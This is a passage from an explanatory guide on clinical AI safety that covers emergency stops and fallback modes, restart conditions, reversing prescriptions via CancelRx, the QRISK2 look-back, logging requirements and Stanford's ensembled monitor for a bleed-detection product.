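| The prescription network has been unreachable for 15 minutes | All renewals | Hold requests, except that physicians handle patients with fewer than three days of tablets |
| The system renews a drug that is not on the permitted list | All renewals | Physicians handle every request |
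| Wrong doses appear only after an update | The new version | Return to the previous version |
| Two patients report the same serious harm from one drug | Renewals of that drug | Physicians handle these requests |
| Physicians refuse twice as many renewals as usual in a week | Nothing yet | A physician approves every renewal until someone finds the cause |

The figures are only placeholders. The last one, in particular, depends on how much the refusal rate varies by chance.

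The scope of a stop determines how much work the fallback creates. Suppose the service handles 400 renewals a day and a physician needs six minutes for each. Stopping everything creates 40 hours of physician work a day. If 60 of the requests come from women under 55, stopping only those creates six hours. The narrow stop is easier to staff, but it's safe only if the fault is confined to that group. An update that broke one question may have broken others. When nobody knows the cause, the physician should stop everything and narrow the scope later.

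A narrow stop also requires good records. The FDA lists a recall of Tandem Diabetes Care insulin pumps for a software defect that could cause an unexpected automatic dose. The defect affects only certain software versions, and only when the pump is paired with Dexcom's G7 sensor. A clinic that has recorded each patient's software version and sensor can phone the patients at risk the same day, instead of having to contact everyone with a Tandem pump.

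After the software stops, some of its decisions may still be on their way to patients. The renewal service could have 30 approved prescriptions waiting to go to pharmacies when the physician presses the button. The stop should hold these as well. Prescriptions that have already gone out need to be reversed, and the patients who received them should be identified during the look-back.

Staff then need a message they can act on. For the broken pregnancy question, it could read: "AI renewals are off for women under 55 since 02:20. Send these requests to the on-call queue. Next update at 08:00." The message should also go to the pharmacies, because patients will be calling them.

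When a warning system is off, the screen itself must also show this. Nurses normally find the absence of a sepsis alert mildly reassuring. Once the system has stopped, the absence of an alert means nothing, but a nurse who missed the message about the shutdown can't tell the difference.

### Conditions for restarting

One person should be able to stop the system, but restarting it should require two people. Pressure to restart is strong once the queue has grown, and the people who repaired the fault often feel it most, so the second person should come from outside that group.

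Before restarting the system, the hospital should know what caused the fault and have tested the repair. In the example from Dennstädt and colleagues, the hospital runs 100 of its own past cases through the software before first using it. The same test would suit a restart if it also included the cases that went wrong and others like them. If a fault affects one patient in 100, there is a 37% chance that 100 randomly chosen cases will include no affected patients.

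The software can also run for a day or two without anyone acting on its decisions, while physicians compare them with their own. The service could then restart at one clinic before the rest.

The contract in the same example gives the vendor 48 hours to explain the cause of a serious incident. Repair and testing come after that, so staff need to be able to sustain the fallback for longer than a weekend.

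### Devices that treat patients continuously

A renewal service can stop for a few hours without much harm, but "off" is a poor fallback mode for a pump that is maintaining a patient's blood pressure, because stopping it for that long would seriously harm the patient.

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives recommendations for devices in which a sensor measures something in the patient, an algorithm decides how to adjust the treatment, and a pump or similar part delivers it. Examples include ventilators that adjust oxygen and anaesthesia machines that adjust the dose of a drug. The guidance does not bind manufacturers, and it leaves most questions about machine learning to discussions with the agency.

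For fallback modes, the guidance refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for this type of controller. It also uses the standard's definition of a fallback mode, which is the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. A fallback mode for a whole service is broader, because a person may start it for any reason.

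Suppose a pump is giving a drug that raises blood pressure, adjusting the rate every minute, and the pressure sensor comes loose. In the FDA's example of a disconnected sensor, the device notifies the user and continues to deliver the drug at a predetermined level. No fixed rate will stay right for long. If the pump holds a high rate and the patient recovers, the pressure will climb too far, and if it switches to a low rate, the pressure may collapse. The fixed rate only gives a nurse time to take over, so the designer has to know how long that takes. If the patient could be in danger after five minutes and the nurse needs eight, the fallback has failed even though the pump worked as designed.

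Under the guidance, a device in fallback mode should not keep the user from taking over safely. The nurse also needs to know why the mode changed, how to fix the problem, how much drug the patient has received and how the vital signs have changed. This history matters because a good controller can mask a patient's decline. If a bleeding patient needs more of the drug every hour, the pump supplies it and the blood pressure stays normal, so the pressure alarm never sounds. A nurse who takes over after six hours without this history may believe the patient is stable.

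Resuming automatic control can also be dangerous. A nurse who gave extra doses by hand must enter them, or the device will underestimate the total dose when it applies its limit. The FDA recommends that the device prompt for these doses, and its guidance also suggests counting drug that the patient has received but not yet responded to. Some limits should hold whatever the algorithm calculates. For instance, a machine that delivers anaesthetic gas should never give less than 21% oxygen, about the level in ordinary air.

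### An insulin pump that loses or distrusts its sensor

With automated insulin delivery, the person who has to take over is often the patient, who may be asleep. The Omnipod 5, made by Insulet, is a small pump worn on the skin that adjusts insulin using readings it receives every five minutes from a separate glucose sensor. Wireless signals travel poorly through the body, so a wearer who rolls over in bed can block the readings.

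If the glucose readings stop, the pump keeps delivering insulin but can no longer adjust it to the wearer's glucose. According to Insulet's *UK Line of Sight Leaflet*, every five minutes the system compares two background rates, one it has calculated and one programmed for manual use, and delivers the lower. An older copy of Insulet's user guide says that the app displays "Limited" after 20 minutes. After an hour, the pump beeps and the phone sounds an alert, which repeats every 15 minutes until the wearer acknowledges it. The pump stays in this state until the readings return or the wearer switches to manual mode.

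Choosing the lower rate makes sense because too much insulin can cause a seizure within hours, while too little usually takes longer to do serious harm. If the two rates are 0.9 and 0.7 units an hour, the wearer gets 5.6 units over an eight-hour night instead of 7.2. They may wake up with high blood sugar, but they are less likely to have a dangerous low while asleep.

Another manufacturer, Medtronic, limits how long the fallback can last. *Safe Basal* describes a state that its MiniMed 770G pump enters after more than five minutes without a reading, in which it delivers insulin at a constant rate based on the wearer's past use. If the wearer hasn't resolved the problem after 90 minutes, the pump switches to manual mode. The time limit keeps the pump from running on an old estimate indefinitely, but it also gives control to someone who may still be asleep.

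A missing sensor reading is easy to detect, but a wrong one is harder because the pump still receives a number that looks normal. Both pumps check for indirect signs. The MiniMed goes into Safe Basal if it has been giving its minimum dose for two and a half hours or its maximum for four, and prompts the wearer to enter a reading from a blood glucose meter. It does the same if the meter and the sensor differ by 35% or more, as when the sensor shows 100 mg/dL and the meter shows 135. The Omnipod sounds an alarm if it has paused insulin or delivered the maximum for too long. The wearer is supposed to check with a meter and then tap "OK", but some people woken at night will probably tap it without checking.

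### The FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors

On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low readings. It traced the fault to one production line and estimated that about 3 million sensors in the United States were affected. About half of those had already been used or had expired.

The company had received 736 reports of severe adverse events worldwide, 57 of them in the United States, and seven reports of deaths, all outside the United States. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* later put the number of serious injuries at 860 as of 7 January 2026, with deaths still at seven. The agency issued an early alert on 2 December 2025 and placed the recall in its most serious class on 4 February 2026. The reported harms are potentially associated with the fault, but the reports don't establish that a sensor caused each injury.

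The sensors were still sending readings, so no missing-data alarm would have sounded. Someone who trusts a falsely low reading may eat sugar or skip insulin, which raises blood glucose further. Abbott's and the FDA's notices describe these decisions but don't say how many of the injured people used automatic pumps. The Libre 3 Plus works with the Omnipod 5, an automatic insulin pump, and Insulet's guide warns that falsely low readings can make the pump suspend insulin for a long time. This can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a buildup of acids in the blood caused by lack of insulin, and to death.

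The pump's indirect checks would catch some of these cases. If the sensor shows 60 while the true value is 200, the pump will pause insulin and, after a while, prompt for a check. But if the sensor reads 40 too low and the pump's target is 120, the pump will settle the wearer at about 160 while showing 120 on the screen. It never pauses insulin for long or reaches its maximum, so it never prompts for a check.

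A second measurement can expose this kind of fault. Abbott's *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION*, its letter to users, says the company learned of the problem from people who reported incorrect low readings, while its public notice says internal testing identified it. Both may be true, since the reports may have prompted the tests. Abbott advises people to use a blood glucose meter when a reading doesn't match their symptoms. That is sensible, but high blood sugar often develops slowly, and people may attribute thirst and tiredness to something else. Meter checks at fixed times would catch errors in people who feel fine, but would bring back some of the finger-pricking the sensors were meant to replace.

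A pump also cannot solve the problem by always assuming that its sensor reads low. In September 2024, the FDA announced a recall of other Libre 3 sensors because they might read too high, which could lead people to take too much insulin (American College of Physicians, 2024).

Hospital software can fail silently in the same way. If a laboratory feed freezes, a sepsis model may keep calculating scores from yesterday's results, and the whole ward will look stable. One inexpensive safeguard is to send the software hourly test data for an invented patient with obvious sepsis. If no alert comes back within five minutes, staff should investigate and treat the system as stopped until they know why. The test patient needs a clear label so that staff don't mistake it for a real patient.

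### What a stop can cost

Stopping a system can remove protection that patients need. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, and sepsis occurred in 7% of them. At that rate, if a hospital that admits 700 patients a week paused its sepsis alerts for a week, about 49 patients with sepsis would go without them. The harm depends on how many of those patients the model would have flagged before staff noticed the sepsis. A hospital should try to find this out before it needs to pause anything.

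The staff may also have become less watchful. A nurse who used to look for early signs of sepsis on every round may have stopped after two years of alerts, and might not start again on the day the alerts stop. In its guidance, the FDA calls this loss of ability through disuse *skill degradation* and lists it among the hazards of automation, but doesn't estimate how quickly it happens. New staff are a harder problem because they may never have worked without the system and so have no old skill to recover.

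Spare capacity may be lowest when a stop is most likely. The pandemic that raised the number of sepsis alerts also left hospitals with sicker patients and exhausted staff. Stopping the renewal service completely would create 40 hours of work a day, enough to occupy five physicians for eight hours each. If only two are available, about 240 patients a day will wait, and some will run out of tablets. The fallback plan should specify which patients go first. Those with the fewest tablets left are an obvious choice, although some drugs are much more dangerous to interrupt than others.

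This is a reason to prefer the narrowest stop that covers the fault, and to use milder measures where they are enough, but not to leave a dangerous system running. When a model produces too many alerts, for example, the hospital could send them to a small team for a few days instead of to every nurse. Patients would keep part of the benefit if the model still finds some of them early.

### A drill for the fallback

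A written fallback plan can fail in practice, for example because nobody answers the phone number it lists. The FDA recommends that manufacturers verify that users can carry out the tasks a fallback mode requires, and hospitals can do the same for their own procedures. The drill below, for a sepsis alert on three wards, keeps the software running in the background to avoid putting patients at risk.

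1. Before the drill, set the standards for passing, such as ten minutes to stop the alerts and 30 minutes for every nurse on duty to know. Assign a nurse who has no other duties to watch the hidden alerts.
2. Phone the person on the rota without warning, describe an invented fault and ask for a stop. Record how long it takes for the alerts to disappear from the wards' screens.
3. After 30 minutes, ask several nurses on each ward whether the system is on and what they should do instead. Include an agency nurse, who may not receive hospital messages.
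4. Run the manual procedure for four hours. If a hidden alert appears, the watching nurse allows a short, agreed time for the ward to notice the patient, then phones. For an obviously ill patient, the call is immediate.
5. Give each ward one written practice case of sepsis without an alert, and record how long staff take to recognise it.
6. Restart the system using the full procedure, including the second signature. Check that old alerts don't all arrive at once.

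Suppose the hidden system flags nine patients during the drill. Clinicians later judge that five of them needed attention, and ward staff had noticed three of those five without the system's help. This is a small sample, but missing two patients in four hours is enough to justify more practice in spotting sepsis by hand. If staff had noticed all five, the hospital could be a little more confident about pausing the system in future.

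The first drill can take place on a weekday morning, but a later one should be at night or on a weekend, when fewer staff are working. Clinicians who use closed-loop pumps should practise on a pump connected to a simulator, because disconnecting a real patient's sensor would create the danger they are preparing for. The renewal service can test its capacity more simply by having physicians handle every request for one day and counting how many are left at five o'clock.

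### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to bring a high-risk system to a halt in a safe state, according to the European Commission's page on the article. The manufacturer must build a way to do this into the product or specify measures for the hospital to carry out.

What counts as a safe state depends on the device. A sepsis alert can go blank if the screen shows that it is off, but a ventilator that cuts off the oxygen when someone presses the stop button has not halted in a safe state. The article does not set triggers, require a rota or specify when a system may restart, so a hospital could have a product with a working stop button that nobody on the night shift is allowed to press. The separate duty on hospitals to give overseers authority and support partly closes this gap. Dennstädt and colleagues take the two duties together to mean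 that overseers need both the authority and the technical means to adapt or deactivate the system.

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

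The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists separately as high-risk, including emergency patient triage. A hospital that uses triage software should ask the manufacturer which date it is working to. Until that date, the EU's Medical Device Regulation continues to apply to software that qualifies as a medical device.

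## Reversing decisions that have already taken effect

If the physician on call stops the renewal service at 2 a.m. on Saturday, she protects the women who would have asked for a renewal on Sunday, but not those who collected their tablets last week and are still taking them.

A physician can cancel one woman's prescription, and an engineer can restore the version of the software that ran before the update. Someone also has to carry out a look-back at every renewal issued while the pregnancy question was missing. Restoring the software isn't enough to close the incident, because patients may still have tablets from those renewals at home.

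### Holding a decision before release

A service can avoid some reversals by waiting before it releases a decision. SpecCheckRx, ordering software for opticians, holds each order for five minutes by default before sending it to the laboratory, and staff can edit or cancel it in that time.

Cancelled hospital orders give some idea of how long a hold should last. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* found that when clinicians cancelled an order within 12 hours, they did so in the first 30 minutes more than half the time. It also cites Koppel and colleagues' earlier finding that 66% of medication orders cancelled within 45 minutes were errors. A half-hour hold would therefore catch many human errors.

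But these figures describe people who noticed their own mistakes. Software doesn't go back over its decisions unless it is built to, so a hold on an AI system's decision is useful only if a person or an automatic check reviews the decision before the hold ends. The renewal service could text the patient a summary ("We are about to send 90 days of lisinopril. Reply STOP if you are or might be pregnant"). It could also compare each batch with the usual pattern. At 400 renewals a day, a two-hour hold keeps about 33 waiting at any moment. If the pregnancy question is unanswered for every woman among them, a simple automatic check can detect that and stop the whole batch from going out.

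Some decisions can't be delayed. An insulin pump, for example, would be useless if it held each dose for half an hour. According to CustomsMobile's *Transmission requirements*, US rules require software to transmit an electronic prescription for a controlled drug, such as a strong opioid, "as soon as possible after signature by the practitioner". Any hold on these prescriptions should therefore come before the practitioner signs.

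### Cancelling a prescription at the pharmacy

In the United States, a prescriber can withdraw an electronic prescription with a message called CancelRx. *CancelRx implementation* explains that the message travels through Surescripts, as the prescription did, and that the pharmacy's software uses an order identifier to match the two. If the software finds a match, it deactivates the prescription at once and notifies the prescriber.

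CancelRx works well under good conditions. *Pharmacy e-Prescription Dispensing Before and After CancelRx Implementation* (Pitts, Olson and colleagues, 2023) studied one health system's own pharmacies for about a year before and a year after CancelRx was introduced. The pharmacies sold 8.0% of prescriptions to patients after the prescriber had discontinued them in the first period, and 1.4% in the second. The study had no comparison group, but the drop was immediate and lasting, so CancelRx is the likely cause.

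Even so, 14% of the discontinued prescriptions in that study produced no cancellation message. This is partly because clinicians can change a medicine on screen in several ways. *Ambulatory Medication Change Workflows' Effect on Communication to Pharmacies* tested five of them. With default settings, "change" was the only single step that notified both the health system's pharmacies and outside ones to stop the old prescription. Recording that the patient was "taking differently" notified neither. Discontinuing the old prescription and then writing a new one also worked, and is probably the easiest rule to teach for corrections.

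The pharmacy's system also has to be able to receive the CancelRx message. *Understanding the Information Needs of Pharmacy Staff Using CancelRx* (Hurley, Giletta and colleagues, 2023) cites 2022 figures showing that 89.9% of pharmacies and 80.3% of prescribers had systems enabled for CancelRx. If prescribers and pharmacies were paired at random, both would have been enabled about 72% of the time. Use has probably grown since then. Surescripts counted 277.8 million CancelRx requests in 2025, although not every request results in a cancellation.

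Matching can also fail, for example when the patient has transferred the prescription to another pharmacy, which may then still fill it. According to a software company's help page, *eRx Cancel and Change FAQs*, pharmacies have 24 to 48 hours to respond. According to another, ScriptSure's *Cancel Prescription*, nobody can cancel a prescription once the patient has picked it up. In *The impact of electronic communication of medication discontinuation (CancelRx) on medication safety*, Pitts, Yang and Woodroof (2022) also found some unintended cancellations in a pilot.

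Pharmacy staff often can't tell why a prescription was cancelled. Hurley and colleagues interviewed 11 staff, who described searching the patient's record to find out whether the prescriber had stopped the drug, changed the dose or replaced it with another. The patient may be waiting at the counter while they search. The usual workaround is a note to the pharmacy, which an AI service could write automatically: "Renewed in error without a pregnancy check. Do not dispense. Ask the patient to call us today."

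For anything urgent, the physician should send the cancellation and then phone both the pharmacy and the patient.

### When there is nothing left to cancel

Once the patient has received the treatment, a clinician can only stop further doses or treat the effects. The table below roughly ranks actions from easiest to hardest to reverse.

| Action | Before it reaches the patient | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
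| Booking a test or referral | Cancel the booking | Little to undo except lost time and worry |
| Renewing daily tablets | Cancel at the pharmacy | Stop the tablets and check for harm |
| Intravenous fluids | Refuse to start them | Stop the infusion; remove fluid with drugs or dialysis |
| A dose of rapid-acting insulin | Suspend the dose | Give sugar or glucagon within minutes |
| A long-acting injection | Withhold it | Treat side effects for weeks until it wears off |
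| Reporting a scan as clear | Correct the report | Call the patient back; the tumour has had time to grow |
| A CT scan | Cancel it | Nobody can remove the radiation dose |
| Removing an organ | Cancel the operation | Replace some of its functions, at best |

*Compensating treatment* means treatment that counteracts an earlier one, such as sugar after too much insulin. It has its own risks. Vitamin K reverses warfarin, but a patient with a mechanical heart valve may then develop a clot. Stopping a drug can also cause harm, since some patients with heart disease get chest pain if they suddenly stop a beta blocker. Because of these risks, software shouldn't automatically reverse its own treatment decisions. A clinician should decide what to do for each patient.

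Decisions *not* to treat are easy to overlook. When software wrongly classes a patient as low risk, there is no order to cancel or pharmacy to phone, and the patient never gets a drug that might have helped.

### Restoring an earlier version

To restore an earlier version of the software, known as *rollback*, engineers need a saved copy of that version and the settings, question lists and code tables that went with it. If the vendor runs the software on its own servers, the hospital can't restore it, so the contract should specify how quickly the vendor must do so. Joyce, Economou and Silcox recommend in *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) that each hospital keep an inventory of its AI tools and decide who is responsible for managing version updates. Without an inventory, staff may not know that an update happened.

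Engineers should also keep a copy of the faulty version. Comparing how the faulty and corrected versions handle old cases is often the quickest way to find out which patients' decisions the fault changed. If the vendor deletes the faulty version when it fixes the problem, finding these patients becomes much harder.

Restoring an earlier version of an AI system changes only future decisions. Wrong scores stay in patients' records, where clinicians and other programs may keep using them. Sometimes there is no good version to restore, because the fault has been there for years.

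### The QRISK2 fault of 2016

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. GPs in England use it to decide whether to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. It is much simpler than most of today's AI systems, but the fault was in the data the formula received, and any system that reads patient records can fail the same way.

ClinRisk developed the calculator, and TPP built it into SystmOne, its record software for GP practices. The calculator and the record software used different codes for diagnoses, so someone had to map one set to the other. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said that some codes were missing before it integrated the tool and that mapping errors then made the problem worse. If a patient's diabetes was recorded under one of the missing codes, for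 example, the calculator could have scored the patient as not having diabetes.

NHS England told practices in a letter, reproduced in Pulse's *In full*, that scores going back to 2009 may have been wrong. The fault arose when the calculator took patients' details automatically from the record, or when a practice used the scores to search for patients. GPs who cleared the form and typed in the details by hand got correct scores.

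TPP found the errors in April 2016. In May, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) had the tool disabled, and GPs who tried to use it saw a message directing them to an online version, according to Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*. Practices learned in stages which patients were affected. Pulse reported that the first lists had around 20 patients per GP partner and went back only to October 2015. On 9 June, MHRA (2016) announced that the problem was fixed. TPP put the total at 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices.

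Some of those patients had since moved to practices that didn't use SystmOne. The NHS's data agency traced them and alerted their new practices on 16 and 29 June, according to NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017).

Most of the errors were small. The main danger was to patients whose score had moved across a treatment threshold, which was 10% for statins from 2014 and 20% before that. NHS England suggested that practices review four groups in this order:

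1. Patients not on statins whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more, or who had a condition that made them high risk anyway.
2. Patients not on statins whose score had risen from below 10% to between 10% and 20%.
3. Patients on statins whose score had fallen from 10% or more to below 10%.
4. Patients with high blood pressure, but no drugs for it, whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more.

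This order makes sense because a missed statin can mean a preventable heart attack, while an unnecessary one usually means some side effects. But TPP calculated the new scores from each patient's latest data, not the data from the original visit. The new scores are right for deciding what to do now, but they can't show whether the decision in 2012 was wrong, because the patient has since aged and may have new illnesses.

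The groups also leave out some of the people the fault may have hurt most. For example, a man would fit none of the four groups if his score was wrongly low in 2012, he had a heart attack in 2014 and he has taken statins and blood pressure drugs ever since. Grant Ingrams, a GP on the British doctors' committee that dealt with the fault, asked at the time what would happen to patients who had already had a heart attack or stroke after the tool missed their risk. NHS England said in its letter that everyone with a clinically significant error needed to be told, but it designed the priority groups to correct current treatment.

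Pulse's *Half of practices haven’t begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores* reports that about half of the 2,500 affected practices had not opened the lists they were sent. In early 2017, NHS England offered practices £6.50 for each affected patient, with TPP paying. That comes to about £1.7 million if practices claimed for 260,000 people. To keep the money, a practice had to review the records by 31 May. It also had to sign a declaration that it had contacted every patient who needed a consultation and started any treatment by 31 October, 18 months after TPP found the fault.

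### The steps of a look-back

The QRISK2 case suggests most of the steps, including some that the NHS had to add late.

1. **Fix the dates and versions.** Find when the fault began, when it ended and which versions, sites and settings had it. Use the widest plausible dates at first. The early QRISK2 lists covered about seven months of a fault that went back seven years.
2. **Rebuild the decisions.** Recover what the system received and what it produced for each patient. Run the same inputs through a corrected version and compare.
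3. **Rank patients by risk.** Put first those whom a call today could still protect from serious harm. Make a separate group for people who may already have been harmed, including those who have died.
4. **Reassess.** A clinician decides what each patient needs now. Many cases need only a look at the record.
5. **Notify patients and their clinicians.** Tell the clinicians first or at the same time, because patients will phone them with questions.
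6. **Record the result for every patient**, including those whom nobody could reach and how often staff tried.

The last step needs care, as the NHS form shows. Practices had to report how many records they had reviewed and how many patients needed a consultation, then declare that they had contacted these patients. The form had no space for the number they could not reach. A practice that couldn't find three patients had to either sign a false declaration or leave the form unsigned and risk its payment.

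### What the logs must contain

A hospital can't rebuild decisions from records it never kept. These are the fields that a look-back needs for each decision.

| Log field | What staff can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Patient identifier, linked to current contact details | Find and reach the patient |
| Date and time | Tell whether the fault was present |
| Versions of the software, model, settings and code tables | Tell which patients got the faulty version |
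| Inputs as the system received them, and their sources | Rerun the decision; the patient's record may have changed since |
| Output, including any score and the wording on screen | See what was wrong and what the clinician read |
| What the clinician did, and who it was | Tell whether the output affected care |
| Identifier of the resulting order | Cancel the right prescription |
| Whether the patient received the treatment, and how much | Tell who is still at risk |

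Hospitals also have to keep the logs for a long time. A hospital that deleted them after two years could not have investigated a fault like the one in SystmOne.

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head, and its maker added machine learning to it in 2021. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in about three years before the change, and has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since. These reports can't establish what caused the injuries, and the current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence linking them to the AI. A log of the software version and the displayed instrument position for each operation would help settle the question and, if there was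 a fault, would identify the affected patients.

Reuters also cites research linking 60 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of FDA authorisation. In a recall, the manufacturer can correct or withdraw a device without anyone reassessing the patients already treated with it.

### Telling patients and their clinicians

Joyce and colleagues point out that clinical AI tools are largely invisible to patients, so patients are less likely to report errors. A message about a fault may be the first time they hear of the system, so it has to explain what the software did as well as what went wrong.

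It also has to tell them what to do about their medicine. During the QRISK2 incident, a GP warned in Pulse that people who heard about the fault might stop taking their statins. The MHRA advised the public to keep taking prescribed medicines and raise any questions at their next routine appointment. That advice suits a drug that works over years, but it would be dangerous for someone taking lisinopril while pregnant.

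NHS England gave practices template letters, but Ingrams told Pulse that patients needed a consultation, not just a letter, if the error had changed the original decision. A consultation seems right for a change of treatment, but a letter is probably enough for someone whose score moved from 4% to 5%.

If a patient on statins has a corrected score of 8%, the score may be low because the statin has lowered the patient's cholesterol. NHS England advised GPs to tell such patients that their untreated score was unknown. The patient could then stay on the drug, or stop it and have the score checked every year.

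A message from the renewal service could read: "On 3 March, our AI system renewed your lisinopril. Because of a software fault, it did not ask whether you might be pregnant. Lisinopril can harm an unborn baby. If you are or might be pregnant, do not take another tablet, and call this number now. A doctor will arrange a different medicine today. If you are sure you are not pregnant, keep taking it." The service admits the fault, and the patient can tell whether she is at risk.

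### From 20,000 decisions to today's calls

If the faulty update went live 50 days before the physician stopped the service, and the service made 400 decisions a day, it made 20,000 decisions in that time. All the numbers here are assumptions.

| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Decisions in the affected period | 20,000 |
| Concerned a woman under 55 | 3,000 |
| Renewed by the system alone | 2,600 |
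| Different women, counting repeat renewals once | 2,200 |
| Taking a drug that can harm a fetus | 240 |
| Collected the tablets | 225 |
| Should still have tablets left | 190 |

With good logs, a computer can do all of this in minutes. The 190 women need a call today. At six minutes each, the calls take 19 hours in total, so five people can finish in about four hours. They should start with anyone who has already reported a pregnancy or whose pharmacy record includes prenatal vitamins. The service can't see these women's full medical records, so the list will include some who have had a hysterectomy, but making an unnecessary six-minute call is better than missing someone who needs one.

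The other women also need follow-up. Staff should cancel the 15 uncollected prescriptions and phone the pharmacies this morning. The 35 women who have probably run out of tablets should get a call within a day or two, because they may have been pregnant while taking the drug or may have got more elsewhere. The remaining 1,960 women were on drugs without this danger and can get a message during the week. Physicians handled the other 400 requests from women under 55, and someone should check a sample to make sure the physicians asked about pregnancy.

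Another 17,000 decisions were about men and older women. If the update deleted other questions, a computer can search all 17,000 for missing answers. If it recorded wrong answers that look normal, staff have to check a sample by hand. Finding no errors in 300 random cases would suggest an error rate below about 1%, which could still mean as many as 170 bad decisions.

By Saturday evening, 140 of the 190 women have answered. Five are pregnant and nine aren't sure. A physician stops the lisinopril for the five and prescribes a replacement the same day, because untreated high blood pressure is also dangerous in pregnancy. The nine stop their tablets and take a pregnancy test. Staff text the 50 who didn't answer, call them again on Sunday and contact their usual doctors on Monday. They also ask the pharmacies to speak to these women before handing over any more tablets. Two weeks later, staff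 still haven't reached four of them. The service should report that it reached 186 of 190 and keep someone responsible for following up the other four.

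## Checking each decision before it takes effect

In the renewal example, staff spent a Saturday phoning 190 women because the service sent renewals without checking that the pregnancy question had an answer. A programmer could have written that check in an afternoon. Other errors need more elaborate checks, up to having a physician watch a whole conversation as it happens. These checks take longer and cost more, and many raise false alarms that somebody has to read.

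### Input checks and fixed rules

An input check looks at the data before the AI system uses it. For a renewal, software can confirm that every required question has an answer, that the blood pressure is physically possible, and that the potassium result is recent enough and belongs to this patient. For a CT scan, it can confirm that the images cover the whole head. If a check fails, the service can ask the patient again, repeat the scan or pass the case to a clinician. Stanford HAI lists flawed input data and poor image quality as risks separate from a model's own uncertainty, so a hospital needs these checks even if it buys a more sophisticated monitor.

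Input checks can't detect a wrong value that looks normal. For example, if a patient copies last year's blood pressure of 128 over 82 into the form, it will pass.

A fixed rule sends a case to a person if the proposed decision breaks a limit set in advance, such as "no lisinopril renewal if potassium is above 5.5". Some developers build most of their system this way. Atman Health (2026), a company working on heart failure treatment, uses a language model to read records and talk to patients, but leaves clinical decisions to a rules engine with more than 9,000 explicit criteria. The engine checks whether anything rules a drug out before proposing it, and records the logic behind each recommendation. These are the company's own claims about a product that the FDA has not yet authorised. Still, fixed rules make mistakes easier to investigate, because the same input always gives the same answer.

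Rules catch only the problems their writers foresaw, and each added rule can stop more good decisions. If a service has 50 rules and each wrongly stops 0.2% of good decisions, together they could stop nearly 10%. Some questions also can't be settled by a rule. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives the arithmetic of a dose as an example of what a preset rule can check. Checking whether a note recorded everything important from a visit, such as a drug the patient stopped because of side effects, requires someone or something to interpret the text.

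### Unfamiliar input

AI models tend to be less reliable on cases unlike those they learned from, so one safeguard is to measure how unusual each new case is. The software turns the case into a list of numbers (age, kidney function, number of medicines and so on), measures its distance from the most similar cases in a reference set, and flags it if that distance is greater than it was for, say, 99% of past cases. The software would send a physician the case of a 19-year-old with kidney disease who takes eleven medicines, even though no rule mentions that combination.

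How unusual a case looks is not a reliable sign of whether the answer is right. The pregnant woman on lisinopril would not stand out, because her pregnancy is missing from the data.

Better methods measure how uncertain the AI model itself is, but most need its training data or internal calculations. Hospitals have neither for the commercial products they buy, according to *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025). The paper's method, the Ensembled Monitoring Model, needs only the product's final answer.

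### Stanford's Ensembled Monitoring Model

The product in this case looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans and answers yes or no. The Stanford team trained five other neural networks to do the same job, using 18,370 scans from a public competition. The team used different designs (two ResNets and three DenseNets) in the hope that the networks would make different mistakes. When a new scan arrives, each of the five networks also answers yes or no, and the monitor counts how many agree with the product.

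The radiologist then sees a message, based on the count, advising increased, similar or decreased confidence in the product's answer compared with usual. The team chose the thresholds using radiologists' advice and the product's accuracy at each level of agreement.

| Submodels that agree with the product | Confidence if the product reports a bleed | Confidence if the product reports no bleed |
|---|---|---|
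| 5 | Increased | Increased |
| 3 or 4 | Similar | Similar |
| 1 or 2 | Decreased | Similar |
| 0 | Decreased | Decreased |

When confidence is decreased, the radiologist should set the product's answer aside and read the scan conventionally. The table allows more disagreement when the product reports no bleed. In that case, the radiologist should trust the answer as much as usual even if four of the five submodels disagree. The team found that a stricter threshold sent too many correctly labelled scans for extra review.

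Fang and colleagues tested the monitor on 2,919 scans from their own institution, 1,315 of which showed a bleed. The main product was commercial and had FDA clearance.

| | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five submodels agreed | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

The monitor clearly helps identify errors, since the product was about four times as likely to be wrong when a submodel disagreed with it. But all five submodels agreed with the product in 138 of its 592 errors, or 23%, and in those cases the radiologist would have received a message of increased confidence. The paper stresses a lower figure, 4%, which is the share of all scans on which the monitor and the product failed together.

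Most of the errors were missed bleeds. The published counts imply that the product missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds in the test set, or about 40%. All five submodels also missed 117 of these, mainly very faint bleeds that are hard for people to spot too. Calcium deposits and tumours can cause false alarms in both the product and the submodels because they can look like blood on a scan. The test scans may have been harder to read than routine ones, so the 40% miss rate is a poor guide to how the product performs elsewhere.

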